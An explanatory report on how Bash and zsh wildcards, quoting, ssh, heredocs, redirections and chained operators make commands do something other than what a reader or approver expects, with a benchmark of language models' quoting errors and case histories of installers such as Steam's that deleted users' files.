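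File names that begin with a dash cause a different problem. Suppose a folder contains `notes.txt`, a subfolder `photos` and a file named `-r`. A reader would expect `rm *` to delete the two files and refuse to delete the subfolder. Instead `rm` receives `-r`, `notes.txt` and `photos`, takes the first as its option for deleting folders, and deletes `photos` with everything in it. The file named `-r` is still there afterward. Quotes make no difference, because `rm` can't tell whether an argument came from a file name. There are two usual corrections:

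- **`rm -- *`** uses a double dash to mark the end of the options. Most standard programs follow this convention, but `echo` and some others don't.
- **`rm ./*`** puts a folder in front of every name, so that no argument begins with a dash. This works with any program.

A pattern can also match less than a reader may expect. `cp -r site/* backup/` leaves `site/.env` and `site/.git` out of the backup because `*` skips hidden files, though a reader may mistake the command for a complete copy of the folder `site`. `cp -r site/. backup/` copies everything.

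People sometimes add `.*` to include hidden files. In older versions of Bash, that pattern also matches `..`, the parent folder, so `chown -R ana .*`, meant to make `ana` the owner of some hidden files, would also change the owner of everything in the parent folder. Recent versions exclude `.` and `..` by default through the `globskipdots` option.

### What the line shows and what it leaves out

A careful reader can catch some of these errors from the text alone. Others require a value or a list of files.

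| Line | What a reader can tell from the text | What the reader has to look up |
|---|---|---|
| `[ -n $x ]` | The test can't detect an empty value | Nothing |
| `rm -r $dir/old` | The value may split or act as a wildcard | The value of `dir` |
| `find . -name *.mp3` | Bash may replace the pattern | The files in the current folder |
| `rm *` | A file name may act as an option | The files in the current folder |
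| `rm -r "$dir/old"` | The quoting is correct | The value of `dir` |
| `cp -r site/* backup/` | The copy will leave out any hidden files | Whether `site` has hidden files |

Only the first line is always wrong. In the next three, the reader can see a risk but can't tell whether it will cause harm this time. Greg's Wiki says `cp $file $target` is fine if you know in advance that neither value contains spaces or wildcards, but it still recommends quotes. A reviewer can reasonably insist on them too, because adding them takes less effort than finding out the values.

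A quoted command such as `rm -rf "$build_dir"` is harder to judge because it follows all the advice about quotes. It can still delete the wrong folder if the variable holds the wrong path, and knowing more about Bash wouldn't help a reader notice. Nor would it help a reader notice that a wildcard matches a file the user wanted to keep.

### The same line in Bash and zsh

A reader also needs to know which shell will run the line. *Differences between zsh and bash* reports that macOS switched its default shell from Bash to zsh in 2019. The two look much alike, but according to the Zsh project's FAQ, they are "different programming languages" and programs written for one generally won't run in the other.

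The main difference is how the shells treat spaces in a variable's value. Zsh's *How to get various things to work*, another part of the FAQ, sets `var` to `foo bar` and passes `$var` to a function that counts its arguments. The function counts 1 argument in zsh and 2 in the older shells sh and ksh, whose rule Bash follows. The table shows how this and other differences affect some of the lines above, with each shell's default settings.

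| Line | Situation | Bash | zsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -r $dir/old` | `dir` holds `My Files` | targets `My` and `Files/old` | targets `My Files/old` |
| `rm $list` | `list` holds `a.txt b.txt` | deletes two files | looks for one file named `a.txt b.txt` |
| `echo $msg` | `msg` contains `*.zip` | prints the names of any zip files | prints `*.zip` |
| `find . -name *.mp3` | no MP3 files in the current folder | runs as intended | prints an error and doesn't start `find` |
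| `rm -r $dir/old` | `dir` is empty | targets `/old` | targets `/old` |

Zsh makes the first line safe but breaks the second, which relies on Bash's word splitting. Neither shell protects against the empty variable.

Experience with a shell doesn't guarantee that a user knows its rules. In *Bash to Zsh* (2019), a Mac user describes switching to zsh and getting the error "no matches found" from a command that had worked in Bash for years. The user writes that Bash expands an unmatched pattern to an empty list, but Bash actually leaves the pattern in place. The command had apparently worked well enough that the user never needed to find this out.

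Zsh also prompts for confirmation before it runs `rm *`, unless the user turns the prompt off. The Zsh manual describes an option that makes the shell wait ten seconds first and ignore anything typed in that time, so that people don't answer "yes" by reflex. Bash has no such prompt. Zsh shows it only in interactive sessions, so a command that an AI agent runs in a non-interactive process would normally skip it.

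Someone reading an agent's command may not know which shell will run it. A script can name its shell in the first line, but a single command usually doesn't. Claude Code's approval prompt is titled "Bash command", but Anthropic's *Tools reference* says only that the tool runs shell commands "in your environment". Claude Skills' *Zsh Compat*, a third-party guide, reports that the tool uses the user's shell, which on a Mac is normally zsh. If so, a Mac user who applies Bash's rules to a "Bash command" may predict the wrong result.

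The agent can also be mistaken about which shell will run its commands. In *Agent uses zsh instead of bash*, a user of the AI code editor Cursor reports that the editor had told the agent the shell was Bash, but the agent's commands ran in zsh. The model would then have been writing commands for Bash while zsh interpreted them.

### Wildcards across tools

Wildcard patterns have spread well beyond shells, into programming languages, build tools and lists of files for Git to ignore. *An Empirical Analysis of the Glob Ecosystem* (Lim, Adkins and Marron, 2026) studied how the meaning of these patterns varies. The researchers automatically extracted 62,713 unique patterns from 1,966 active GitHub projects written mainly in Python, JavaScript, shell, Go, PHP or Ruby. When they checked the results for 150 projects by hand, they found that the method had caught 94% of the patterns and that 99% of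 what it caught was genuine.

About 91% of the patterns contained a plain `*`, while 5% used `**`, which also searches subfolders, and 0.5% used `?`. Only four features worked in all six languages: `*`, `?`, sets of characters in square brackets, and explicit patterns for hidden files.

Even within one language, the same pattern can match different files depending on the function, the operating system or the machine's settings. Python's `glob.glob()` leaves out hidden files by default, while its `pathlib.Path.glob()` includes them. One programmer's `*.txt` matched a file ending in `.TXT` on Windows but not on Linux. A Bash user reported that `rm [a-z]*` deleted files in production that it had left alone in development, because the machine's language settings determine which letters fall between a and z.

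To find out what trouble this causes, the researchers gathered 1,355 GitHub issues, 444 entries from a database of security vulnerabilities, and 361 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, all from 2018 to 2024. They sorted these 2,160 items by keyword, then refined the categories by hand.

| Main problem | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 530 | 24.5% |
| Missing features | 508 | 23.5% |
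| Reliability | 392 | 18.1% |
| Usability | 246 | 11.4% |
| Compatibility | 91 | 4.2% |
| Performance | 81 | 3.8% |
| Other | 312 | 14.4% |

Lim and colleagues emphasize that security is the largest category, but a fifth of the items came from a vulnerability database, so the sample was bound to contain many security problems.

Few items described anything close to misreading. Forty described a pattern that worked in one tool and failed in another. The paper gives the number of cases of confusion about syntax as 18 in one passage and 13 in another, but either figure is less than 1% of the total. In most of these cases, programmers expected a library to follow the shell's rules.

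Like the counts of regular expression bugs, these figures leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, such as a folder copied without its hidden files. Shell projects also supplied only 8% of the patterns, and 91% of all patterns came from configuration files rather than code. But the study shows that a programmer can know one tool's rules well and still wrongly predict which files a pattern will match in another.

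The paper itself contains an example of this confusion, stating that Bash's recursive wildcards match hidden files. According to the Bash manual, they do so only if the user has turned on the `dotglob` option.

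## How do nested quotes, redirections and chained operators mislead a reader?

A reader often needs information that isn't on the line to interpret a variable or wildcard. Quotes, redirections and operators are usually visible there, but the reader has to know which program will act on each one and when. Parts of the line may run in a different order, in a different folder or on a different machine than the reader expects.

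### Commands for another machine

Programmers use `ssh` to run commands on another computer. Suppose Ana works on a machine named `laptop` and connects to one named `server`. Both run Bash, which stores the machine's name in the variable `HOSTNAME`.

| Typed on the laptop | Text that `ssh` sends | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `ssh server "echo $HOSTNAME"` | `echo laptop` | `laptop` |
| `ssh server 'echo $HOSTNAME'` | `echo $HOSTNAME` | `server` |
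| `ssh server "echo '$HOSTNAME'"` | `echo 'laptop'` | `laptop` |

The laptop's shell fills in a double-quoted variable before `ssh` starts, but leaves a single-quoted one for the server's shell to fill in. In the third line, the single quotes are inside double quotes, so the laptop's shell treats them as ordinary characters and still fills in the variable. A reader who looks only at the quotes nearest the variable will predict the wrong name.

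ShellCheck, a linter that flags suspicious code in shell scripts without running them, warns about the first line. *SC2029*, its page on that warning, notes that some people want the laptop to expand the variable and can ignore the warning.

The same mistake can also delete files. Suppose the server defines `APP_DIR` and Ana's laptop doesn't. If she types `ssh server "rm -rf $APP_DIR/*"`, her laptop replaces the variable with nothing and the server receives `rm -rf /*`. With single quotes, the server would delete only the contents of the application's folder.

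### Text that two shells parse

According to the blog post *SSH quoting*, `ssh` can send the command only as a single string, so it joins its arguments with spaces. A shell on the remote machine then parses that string again, without the protection of any quotes that the local shell removed.

The command `bash -c` starts a new Bash and runs the string that follows. On one machine, `bash -c "cd /tmp/build && rm -rf *"` empties the folder `/tmp/build`. Putting `ssh server` in front of it changes what it deletes:

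1. The laptop's shell removes the quotes and gives `ssh` four arguments: `server`, `bash`, `-c` and `cd /tmp/build && rm -rf *`.
2. `ssh` joins the last three into `bash -c cd /tmp/build && rm -rf *`.
3. The server's shell finds an unquoted `&&` and divides the text into two commands.
4. The first command, `bash -c cd /tmp/build`, runs a plain `cd` in a separate process, because Bash takes only the first argument after `-c` as the command to run. It succeeds, but the server's shell stays where it was.
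5. The server's shell runs `rm -rf *` in the folder where it started, normally Ana's home folder.

The post works through the same steps with `pwd`, a harmless command that prints the current folder. Its author agrees that the behavior is confusing but thinks too many other programs rely on `ssh` for anyone to change it now.

The next table compares three commands that a hurried reader could take to mean the same thing. The comparison applies to a server where `/tmp/build` exists.

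| Typed on the laptop | What the command deletes, apart from hidden files |
|---|---|
| `ssh server 'cd /tmp/build && rm -rf *'` | the contents of `/tmp/build` on the server |
| `ssh server bash -c "cd /tmp/build && rm -rf *"` | the contents of Ana's home folder on the server |
| `ssh server cd /tmp/build && rm -rf *` | the contents of the current folder on the laptop |

In the third command, the laptop's shell acts on the `&&` itself, so only the `cd` runs on the server.

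Double quotes around a variable also protect less when a second shell reads the command. If `dir` holds `My Files`, then `ssh server "rm -r $dir/old"` looks properly quoted, and the laptop passes the quoted text as one argument. The server then splits the path at its space and tries to delete `My` and `Files/old`. *ssh eats my word boundaries!*, a page of Greg's Wiki, demonstrates this with the `args` helper, which counts 2 arguments when run directly and 3 when the same command goes through `ssh`.

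Operators inside a variable's value also take effect when a second shell parses the command. A single shell treats a semicolon in the value as ordinary text, but if `dir` holds `a; rm -r b`, the command `ssh server "ls $dir"` lists `a` and then deletes `b`. ShellCheck suggests adding another layer of quoting with Bash's `printf %q`, which rewrites a value so that the second shell reads it as plain text.

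### Quotes inside quotes

In `cd "$(dirname "$f")"`, `dirname` finds the folder part of a path and `cd` moves there. Greg's Wiki points out that a C programmer would expect the first double quote to pair with the second and the third with the fourth. Bash instead treats the quotes inside `$( )` as a separate pair, so the inner quotes protect `$f` and the outer quotes protect the result of `dirname`.

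Double quotes nest this way only inside a substitution. In `bash -c "ls "$f""`, the second quote closes the first and leaves `$f` unquoted.

Quotes around a command substitution don't protect a variable inside it, because the two layers of quoting are independent. Dong and colleagues give the example of a variable `x` that holds the script path `test folder/test.bash`. In `"$( $x )"`, Bash splits the path at the space and runs `test` with the argument `folder/test.bash`. The script never runs, and no error appears because `test` is a real command that prints nothing. The correct form is `"$( "$x" )"`.

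### Heredocs

A heredoc is a block of lines that the shell passes to a command as input. The writer chooses a word, often `EOF`, to mark where the block ends. The following lines are meant to delete a cache on the server:

```
ssh server << EOF
dir=/srv/app
rm -rf "$dir/cache"
EOF
```

The laptop's shell expands the variables in the block before it sends anything. If `dir` has no value on the laptop, the server receives `rm -rf "/cache"` and deletes the wrong folder, even though the line above sets `dir` correctly. In ShellCheck's *SC2087* example, a heredoc stores a description of the machine in `x` and prints `$x`, but the output is blank for the same reason.

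If the first line ends with `<< 'EOF'`, the laptop sends the block unchanged and the server expands `$dir` to `/srv/app`. The form `<< "EOF"` does the same, although double quotes allow variables to expand almost everywhere else. When the first `EOF` is unquoted, the laptop expands a variable inside the block even if it has single quotes around it. In a long heredoc, a reader may have to scroll back many lines to see which machine will expand a variable.

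### The order of redirections

The code `2>&1` sends a program's error messages, which use channel 2, to the place where its normal output, channel 1, is going at that moment. Bash processes redirections from left to right, so moving the code changes the result:

| Line | First step | Second step | Where errors go |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cmd >file 2>&1` | output goes to the file | errors go where output now goes | the file |
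| `cmd 2>&1 >file` | errors go where output now goes, the screen | output goes to the file | the screen |

`2>&1` sends errors to wherever the output is going at that moment, and redirecting the output later doesn't move the errors. A reader may assume that it does. With `command 2>&1 > log.txt`, the log would contain no error messages, and someone might conclude that everything had worked.

The GNU manual uses two `ls` commands to explain how the order of redirections changes the result. In 2009, a user named lehe quoted that explanation in a Bash mailing list post, *order of redirections*, and still asked which step came first. Holen, who wrote ShellCheck, included `cmd 2>&1 > log` in a quiz of 16 faulty or risky lines. The quiz shows what he considered easy to miss, but his post doesn't report how many people missed it.

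### Files that the shell opens first

`sort f > f` leaves the file `f` empty, although it looks as if it would replace `f` with a sorted copy. The shell opens the file on the right of `>` and erases its contents before `sort` starts, as the textbook chapter *Building Tools with the Unix Shell* explains. This happens even if the command fails. If someone mistypes `sort` in `srot f > g`, the shell empties `g` before reporting that it can't find the program.

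A pipeline that reads and writes the same file is unpredictable. In `grep foo file.txt | sed 's/foo/bar/g' > file.txt`, `grep` starts to read the file while the `>` redirection empties it. According to ShellCheck's *SC2094*, the file will probably end up empty, though part of it may survive. Greg's Wiki adds that some pipelines can instead make the file grow until it fills the disk. The usual fix is to write to a temporary file and then rename it.

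The shell that opens the file may also lack permission to write to it. In `sudo echo 3 > /proc/sys/vm/drop_caches`, only `echo` runs with administrator rights. ShellCheck's *SC2024* explains that the user's own shell opens the file before `sudo` starts, so an ordinary user gets an error. With `echo 3 | sudo tee /proc/sys/vm/drop_caches`, `tee` runs as administrator and opens the file itself.

That mistake is easy to notice because the command fails. The reverse case can succeed and expose private data. `sudo cat /etc/shadow > copy.txt` reads protected password data as administrator, but the user's shell creates `copy.txt`, which other users can read on many systems.

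A redirection can also look like a comparison. `[ $n > 7 ]` creates an empty file named `7`, or empties an existing one, though it appears to test whether `n` is greater than 7. It succeeds whenever `n` holds a simple value such as 3. `[[ $n > 7 ]]` does compare, but as text, so 10 counts as less than 7 because "1" comes before "7". The numerical test is `[ "$n" -gt 7 ]`.

### Why `a && b || c` is not if-then-else

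Programmers often read `a && b || c` as "if a, then b, otherwise c". The two differ when `a` succeeds and `b` fails.

| `a` | `b` | Commands that run in `a && b || c` | Commands that run in `if a; then b; else c; fi` |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | `a`, `b` | `a`, `b` |
| succeeds | fails | `a`, `b`, `c` | `a`, `b` |
| fails | doesn't run | `a`, `c` | `a`, `c` |

Holen's quiz includes the line `[[ $keep = [yY] ]] && mv file /backup || rm file`. It seems to move the file to a backup folder if the user answers "y" and delete it otherwise. But if the user answers "y" and the backup disk is full, `mv` fails and Bash runs `rm`, deleting the file the user asked to keep.

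ShellCheck's *SC2015* discusses `[[ $dryrun ]] && echo "Would delete file" || rm file`, which should only print a message during a trial run. But if the script runs with standard output closed, `echo` fails and Bash deletes the file. A full if-then-else avoids this. The short form is fine when the last command should run if either of the first two fails, as in `cd build && make || echo "Build failed"`.

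Some people discover the difference only when their own code behaves unexpectedly. In *Possible bug in bash* (2022), the user flyingrhino reported that a script printed "SHOULD NOT DISPLAY" after a successful test. The block after `&&` ended with `ls x`, which failed because `x` did not exist. Velázquez (2022) replied that Bash was working correctly and that the line was not an if-then-else.

The opposite order, `a || b && c`, misleads people who expect the rules of C. Bash, unlike C, gives the two operators equal priority, and according to GNU's *Lists of Commands*, it works through them from left to right. Take this line:

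```
[ -e in-use ] || echo "Deleting cache" && rm -rf cache
```

In `[ -e in-use ] || echo "Deleting cache" && rm -rf cache`, a C programmer would group the last two commands and conclude that nothing happens if a file named `in-use` exists. Bash groups the first two. If the file exists, the test succeeds, so Bash skips the message but still deletes the cache. Braces make the intended grouping explicit: `[ -e in-use ] || { echo "Deleting cache" && rm -rf cache; }`.

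Cengia (2017) misread a short line with this order while answering a question on a Bash help list. He first explained `a && b || c`, then wrote that he had misread the question and wasn't completely sure about the reverse order. He settled it by running the line with braces in both positions. One mailing-list exchange can't show how common such misreadings are, but Cengia made this one even though he knew about the if-then-else trap.

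A programmer can also misjudge where one command ends. Another line in Holen's quiz is `find dir -exec cp {} /backup && rm {} \;`, in which `-exec` makes `find` run a command on each file. Bash ends the `find` command at `&&`, so `find` stops with an error because its `-exec` instruction is incomplete, and `rm` never runs. A reader who misses this could think that `find` copies each file and then deletes it.

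### Changing folder before deleting

A script that deletes a folder's contents often moves into the folder first. A single symbol between the two commands can determine whether the deletion is safe.

| Line | If `build` exists | If `build` is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `cd build; rm -rf *` | empties `build` | empties the current folder |
| `cd build && rm -rf *` | empties `build` | deletes nothing |
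| `cd build & rm -rf *` | empties the current folder | empties the current folder |

In the first line, `cd` prints an error if `build` is missing, but the semicolon makes Bash run the next command anyway. Greg's Wiki uses a similar example and calls the possible result "a major disaster". In the last line, the single `&` runs `cd` in a separate background copy of the shell, so `rm` runs in the original directory. All three lines leave hidden files in place.

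In `cd $dir && rm -rf *`, the `&&` stops `rm` from running only if `cd` fails. If `dir` is empty, the shell runs a plain `cd`, which normally moves to the user's home folder and succeeds, so `rm` deletes the contents of that folder. Writing `cd "${dir:?}" && rm -rf *` prevents this.

### Failures inside a pipeline

A pipeline normally takes the exit status of its last command, so if that command succeeds, an `&&` after the pipeline runs the next command even if an earlier one failed. This is often convenient, because `grep` returns 1 when it finds no matches, and in `sort big.txt | head`, `sort` may fail just because `head` stopped reading after ten lines.

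It is dangerous when a later command relies on the whole pipeline having worked:

```
tar -cf - photos | gzip > photos.tar.gz && rm -r photos
```

A reader would probably take `tar -cf - photos | gzip > photos.tar.gz && rm -rf photos` to mean "compress the folder, and delete the original only if that worked". `tar` packs the folder into a single stream and `gzip` compresses it. If `tar` can't read one of the photos, it leaves that photo out and reports failure. `gzip` still succeeds in compressing what it received, so Bash deletes the folder, including the photo that isn't in the archive.

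With `set -o pipefail`, the pipeline fails if any of its commands fails, and Bash keeps the folder. Janetakis, who blogs for developers, combines this option with a temporary file that he renames only after the pipeline finishes. But a script may turn the option on hundreds of lines earlier, so a reader looking at a single line can't tell whether it is active.

A variable set in a pipeline can also lose its value. In `echo logs | read dir; rm -r "$dir/old"`, the `read` command stores the word `logs` in `dir`. Bash normally runs `read` in a separate process, and the value is lost when that process ends. If `dir` had no value before, `rm` targets `/old`. In zsh, the last command of a pipeline can run in the main shell, so the same line targets `logs/old`.

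### Faults in commands that AI models write

Most of these examples come from manuals and lists of warnings, which can't show whether an AI agent would propose such a command. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models write commands full of quotes and special characters. Nobody in the study read or approved the commands, so it shows which faults an approver may face but not how well people would spot them.

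To decide which kinds of fault to test, the researchers first collected real failures. They found 86 in their own sessions with coding agents, 50 with Codex and 36 with Claude. They also screened 412 public reports, read 34 in full, and kept 17 in which the model itself had written a faulty command. Five of those involved a second shell or other parser, such as `ssh` or an inner `bash -c`. These counts don't show how often agents make each mistake.

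The benchmark has 56 tasks in 14 families, including writing exact text to a file, renaming files with awkward names, searching for special characters and making Git commits. Each family has one easy task and three with hazardous text. In one of the hazardous tasks, the model must create a file containing backslashes, backquotes, both kinds of quotation mark and the characters `$(pwd)`. The obvious `echo` command fails because the shell runs the commands embedded in the text instead of writing them to the file.

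A model gets one attempt per task. The researchers run its command in a fresh folder and check the result, such as the exact contents of a file or the arguments a program received. Any command that produces the right result passes. To test the checks, they damaged correct results in 197 ways, for example by changing one byte of a file, and the checks rejected every damaged result.

Exit status doesn't reliably show whether a command worked. Depending on the test conditions, between 23% and 47% of failed commands in runs with six models returned zero, the code for success. So an approver who sees no error message can't assume that the command did what it was supposed to do.

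The main experiment compared three conditions. The researchers first ran each command directly, then pasted it unchanged between the double quotes of `bash -c "..."`, so that a second shell had to parse it. Finally, they told the model about the extra shell and asked for a new command. They queried the models in July 2026.

| Model | Run directly | Same command, extra shell | New command, model told about the extra shell |
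|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 28.6% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 25.0% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 30.4% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4% | 28.6% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94.6% | 30.4% | 91.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 26.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% |

The best models made few mistakes when their commands ran directly. With more computing effort, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 each solved all 56 tasks even with the extra shell, once they knew about it. An approver reviewing a strong model's commands may therefore see few quoting errors in ordinary use, which could make the remaining errors easier to overlook.

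The extra shell broke 292 of the 415 commands that had worked directly, and success fell even on the easy tasks. The researchers deliberately added the shell carelessly, but sending the commands through a real `ssh` connection gave the same success rate for seven of the eight models and differed by one task for the eighth. All 292 commands worked again when the researchers quoted each one properly before passing it on, or ran it from a temporary script.

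These faults would be hard to find by reading the command alone, because each command was valid by itself and the problem came from how it reached the shell. ShellCheck flagged only 35% of the commands that failed because of the extra shell, and 11% of those that did not fail.

Only 55% of the commands that GPT-5.6-sol wrote for the extra shell worked when the researchers ran them directly. A reviewer therefore has to know how the agent will run a command to judge whether its quotes are right. Li and colleagues examined the code of six agent systems and found several methods. Codex passes the text to a shell with `-c`, AutoGen saves it in a temporary file and runs that, and the part of OpenHands they examined splits the text into arguments and starts the program without a shell. With that last method, the program would receive a pattern such as `*.txt` unexpanded.

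## How did installers and updaters come to delete their users' files?

An updater often has to remove the old copy of a program before installing a new one, so its script may well run `rm -rf` on a path that it computes. If the path is wrong, the script deletes something else from the machines of people who have never read the script. The best-documented accident of this kind happened in January 2015 to Linux users of Steam, Valve's game store.

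### What the user reported

On January 14, 2015, a user called keyvin opened a bug report in Valve's GitHub tracker for Steam for Linux. According to the report, reproduced in Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened*, he had moved his Steam folder to another drive and left a symbolic link in its old place to redirect programs to the new location. Steam then failed to start. It let him browse for the folder, couldn't find it when he pointed to it, and crashed.

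When he restarted Steam, it reinstalled itself and everything looked fine. Then he noticed that it had apparently deleted every file he owned, from the root directory down, including those on the 3-terabyte external drive that held his backups. Most of the important files were also in the cloud, and he called the loss "a huge hassle" but not a disaster.

keyvin didn't know the cause and said so. The explanations that follow came from other people, who had the script but not his machine.

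### How `STEAMROOT` became empty

The script, `steam.sh`, works out its own location near the beginning and deletes the contents of that folder much later. These are the lines that matter:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
...
# Scary!
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues explain how the first line can fail in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*. In Bash, `$0` holds the name used to start the script. `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it, which normally leaves the script's folder. `cd` moves to that folder, `echo $PWD` prints its full path, and Bash stores the printed text in `STEAMROOT`.

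The table shows three ways to start a copy of the script in `/opt/steam`. In the second and third, the user is already in that folder.

| Typed | `$0` | `${0%/*}` | Result of `cd` | `STEAMROOT` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/opt/steam/steam.sh` | `/opt/steam/steam.sh` | `/opt/steam` | succeeds | `/opt/steam` |
| `./steam.sh` | `./steam.sh` | `.` | succeeds | `/opt/steam` |
| `bash steam.sh` | `steam.sh` | `steam.sh` | fails | empty |

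In the last row there is no slash to remove, so the script's own name remains. `cd` can't move into a file, so the `&&` makes Bash skip `echo` and the command substitution produces no text. Bash gives the assignment a failing exit status, but the script didn't check it. The next line copied the empty value into a second variable.

A reviewer checking the first line for missing quotes would have found a pair missing around `$PWD`. This fault would corrupt a folder name containing two consecutive spaces, but it had nothing to do with the deletion.

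### From an empty variable to the whole disk

The quotes in `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` are correct, but they can't supply a missing value. When `STEAMROOT` is empty, Bash expands the pattern `/*`, and the command that runs looks something like this:

```
rm -rf /bin /boot /dev /etc /home /lib /media ...
```

The GNU version of `rm`, which most Linux systems use, has a `--preserve-root` option, normally on by default, that stops it from deleting the root directory, `/`. A commenter at GamingOnLinux explained that this didn't help because `rm` never received `/` as an argument. Bash had already replaced the pattern with a list of folders, and the option doesn't stop `rm` from deleting `/home`.

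File permissions limited the damage. According to an article from The Register, which a participant pasted into a forum thread started by wpegg (2015), Steam running under an ordinary account would delete whatever that account owned, including files on attached backup drives and network shares, but not the administrator's system files. The computer would still start. But most people would rather lose the system files, which they can restore by reinstalling Linux in an hour, than irreplaceable files such as photographs.

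### Why the script ran the line at all

An empty `STEAMROOT` does no harm until the script deletes something. The `rm` line was in a function called `reset_steam`, which wipes a broken installation so that Steam can start again. A member of an Arch Linux forum posted the relevant lines of his copy in the thread *[SOLVED] Possible Serious Steam Bug* (ewaller, 2015). The script set `STEAMROOT` on line 18, ran `rm` on line 468, and called `reset_steam` on line 549 if the user had started the script with `--reset`.

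keyvin didn't mention using that option, so his case needs another trigger. There are several partial explanations:

- bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* (2015) reported that the script also ran the line when Steam's data folder was missing.
- A second user lost his home folder just by starting `steam.sh` with a debugging setting, according to Neowin.
- Hackaday's *How A Steam Bug Once Deleted All Of Someone’s User Data*, a later retrospective, attributes the reset to another variable that had no value.
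- A member of the Arch forum wrote that a Valve employee had found a way to reproduce the deletion without `--reset`.

These accounts are compatible, but none establishes what happened on keyvin's machine. Too little is known about how he started Steam to say why `cd` failed. Techgage tried to reproduce the fault on a virtual machine running Linux Mint and couldn't, possibly because Steam had put its folder in a different place there. Greenberg, in *Understanding the POSIX Shell as a Programming Language*, blames an "unexpected filesystem arrangement", which is vague, but the evidence probably doesn't support anything more specific.

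The function made one check before deleting files. A poster in wpegg's thread noticed that it returned without doing anything if `$STEAMROOT` contained a file named `steam_dev.cfg`. When the variable was empty, the function looked for `/steam_dev.cfg`, which an ordinary machine doesn't have. The poster suggested creating that file as a stopgap but didn't promise that it would work.

### Valve's response and the fix

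Valve told GamesBeat that only a handful of users had reported the problem, all after moving their Steam installation by hand. It had not managed to reproduce the deletion but was adding checks while it investigated. By January 17, a reader of GamingOnLinux had found this version in the test release:

```
if [ "$STEAMROOT" != "" ]; then
  rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
fi
```

Valve's *Steam Client Update Released* (January 19, 2015) announced to everyone, in one line, a fix for "a rare bug where Steam could delete user files when failing to start".

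The new test prevents the deletion that keyvin suffered, but it doesn't check that `STEAMROOT` names Steam's folder, or even that it names a folder. In *Moved ~/.local/share/steam. Ran steam. It deleted everything owned by user* (stkhlm, 2015), a discussion on the programmers' site Hacker News, one participant pointed out that any test of this kind fails if an earlier line adds a slash to an unset variable. The value is then `/`, which isn't empty, so the deletion goes ahead.

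An uninstaller can also delete users' files when no variable is empty and the path is correct. GamingOnLinux quotes Valve's warning about the Windows version of Steam, whose uninstaller deleted the entire folder that contained Steam. If a user had accidentally installed Steam directly in `C:\Program Files\`, the uninstaller would delete the other programs there too.

### iTunes, Bumblebee and Kyoto

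In 2001 an installer for Apple's music program iTunes wiped users' drives. A reader's comment under Hackaday's retrospective recalls that it happened on Macs where the drive's name contained a space. The installer used a path without quotes, and word splitting did the rest. In simplified form, the command was:

```
rm -rf $volume/Applications/iTunes.app
```

Suppose `volume` holds `/Volumes/Music Disk`. Bash splits the path at the space, so `rm` receives `/Volumes/Music` and `Disk/Applications/iTunes.app`. If the Mac has another drive called `Music`, `rm` deletes everything on it. If the drive's name begins with a space, the first argument is `/Volumes/`, the folder where macOS makes all attached drives available. The command works as intended on a drive without a space in its name, so a developer who tested it on such a drive would have seen no problem. Double quotes around the path would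 have prevented this accident, but not the one with Steam.

Bumblebee is open-source software for laptops with Nvidia graphics chips. In 2011 its installer deleted `/usr`, the folder that holds most of a Linux system's programs, and Lazarek and colleagues write that this left machines unable to start. The cause was a stray space before `/lib`:

```
rm -rf /usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg
```

The author meant to delete one folder deep inside `/usr`, but a space in the path gave `rm` two targets, the first of which was `/usr` itself. The line has no variables, wildcards or quotes, so Bash passed on exactly what the author had typed. `rm`'s safeguard against deleting `/` doesn't cover `/usr`, and the installer ran with administrator rights, so file permissions didn't block the deletion.

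A participant in the Hacker News discussion described the same mistake at a former employer that made control systems for solar power plants. Somebody confused `rm -rf /bin/*` with `rm -rf / bin/*` in an installation package. By his account, the mistake disabled about 100 small computers at remote sites and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. This is an anonymous recollection, but the mechanism is plausible.

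In December 2021, a backup script deleted about 77 terabytes of research data from Kyoto University's supercomputer storage. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which had supplied the system, told the university that its staff had replaced the script with a new version while the old one was still running. Bash reads a script piece by piece as it runs, so it continued from the middle of the new version. There it ran a `find` command meant to delete old log files, but it had never set the variables the command used, so the command deleted researchers' files instead. Someone reviewing the new version from top to bottom would have seen the variables set before the command used them.

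### What a reader needed to know

These accidents differ in how much a reader would have had to know, beyond the line itself, to predict them.

| Case | What the reader needed | What the reader would then see |
|---|---|---|
| Bumblebee, 2011 | The line alone | `rm` has two targets, and one is `/usr` |
| iTunes, 2001 | A quoting rule | Bash will split a drive name that contains a space |
| Steam, 2015 | Another part of the script | `STEAMROOT` is empty if `cd` fails |
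| Kyoto, 2021 | The state of the machine | An older copy of the script is still running |

The Steam case doesn't fit neatly into one row. A reader who knew the rules for empty variables could tell from the `rm` line that an empty `STEAMROOT` would be catastrophic. The reader had to find and understand the assignment on line 18 to learn that it could be empty, and had to know how Steam had started and what had happened to its folder to tell that it would be empty on a particular day.

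The effect of the iTunes line also depends on the machine, but a reviewer could have asked for quotes without knowing any customer's drive name. At Kyoto, a reviewer had no equivalent fix to request and would have had to ask how the new script would reach the server.

Experience with Bash helps most in the iTunes case. The Bumblebee case requires hardly any, because a beginner who knows that spaces separate arguments knows enough. In the other two cases, Bash experience isn't enough.

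### Could anyone have seen it?

Many programmers thought the Steam bug was obvious. "That should never have passed a code review", one wrote in the Hacker News discussion, adding that any `rm` in a shell script deserves suspicion. Another called it a possible "rookie mistake". Several reports took the comment directly above the deletion, `# Scary!`, as proof that the programmer had known the risk.

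The comment shows that the programmer was uneasy about the line, but not why. Anyone might feel nervous about a command that recursively deletes a folder, even if they were sure the path was right. If the programmer had realized that `STEAMROOT` could be empty, adding the test would have taken a minute. Probably the most useful criticism came from one participant, who said a reviewer should have asked what was scary about the line.

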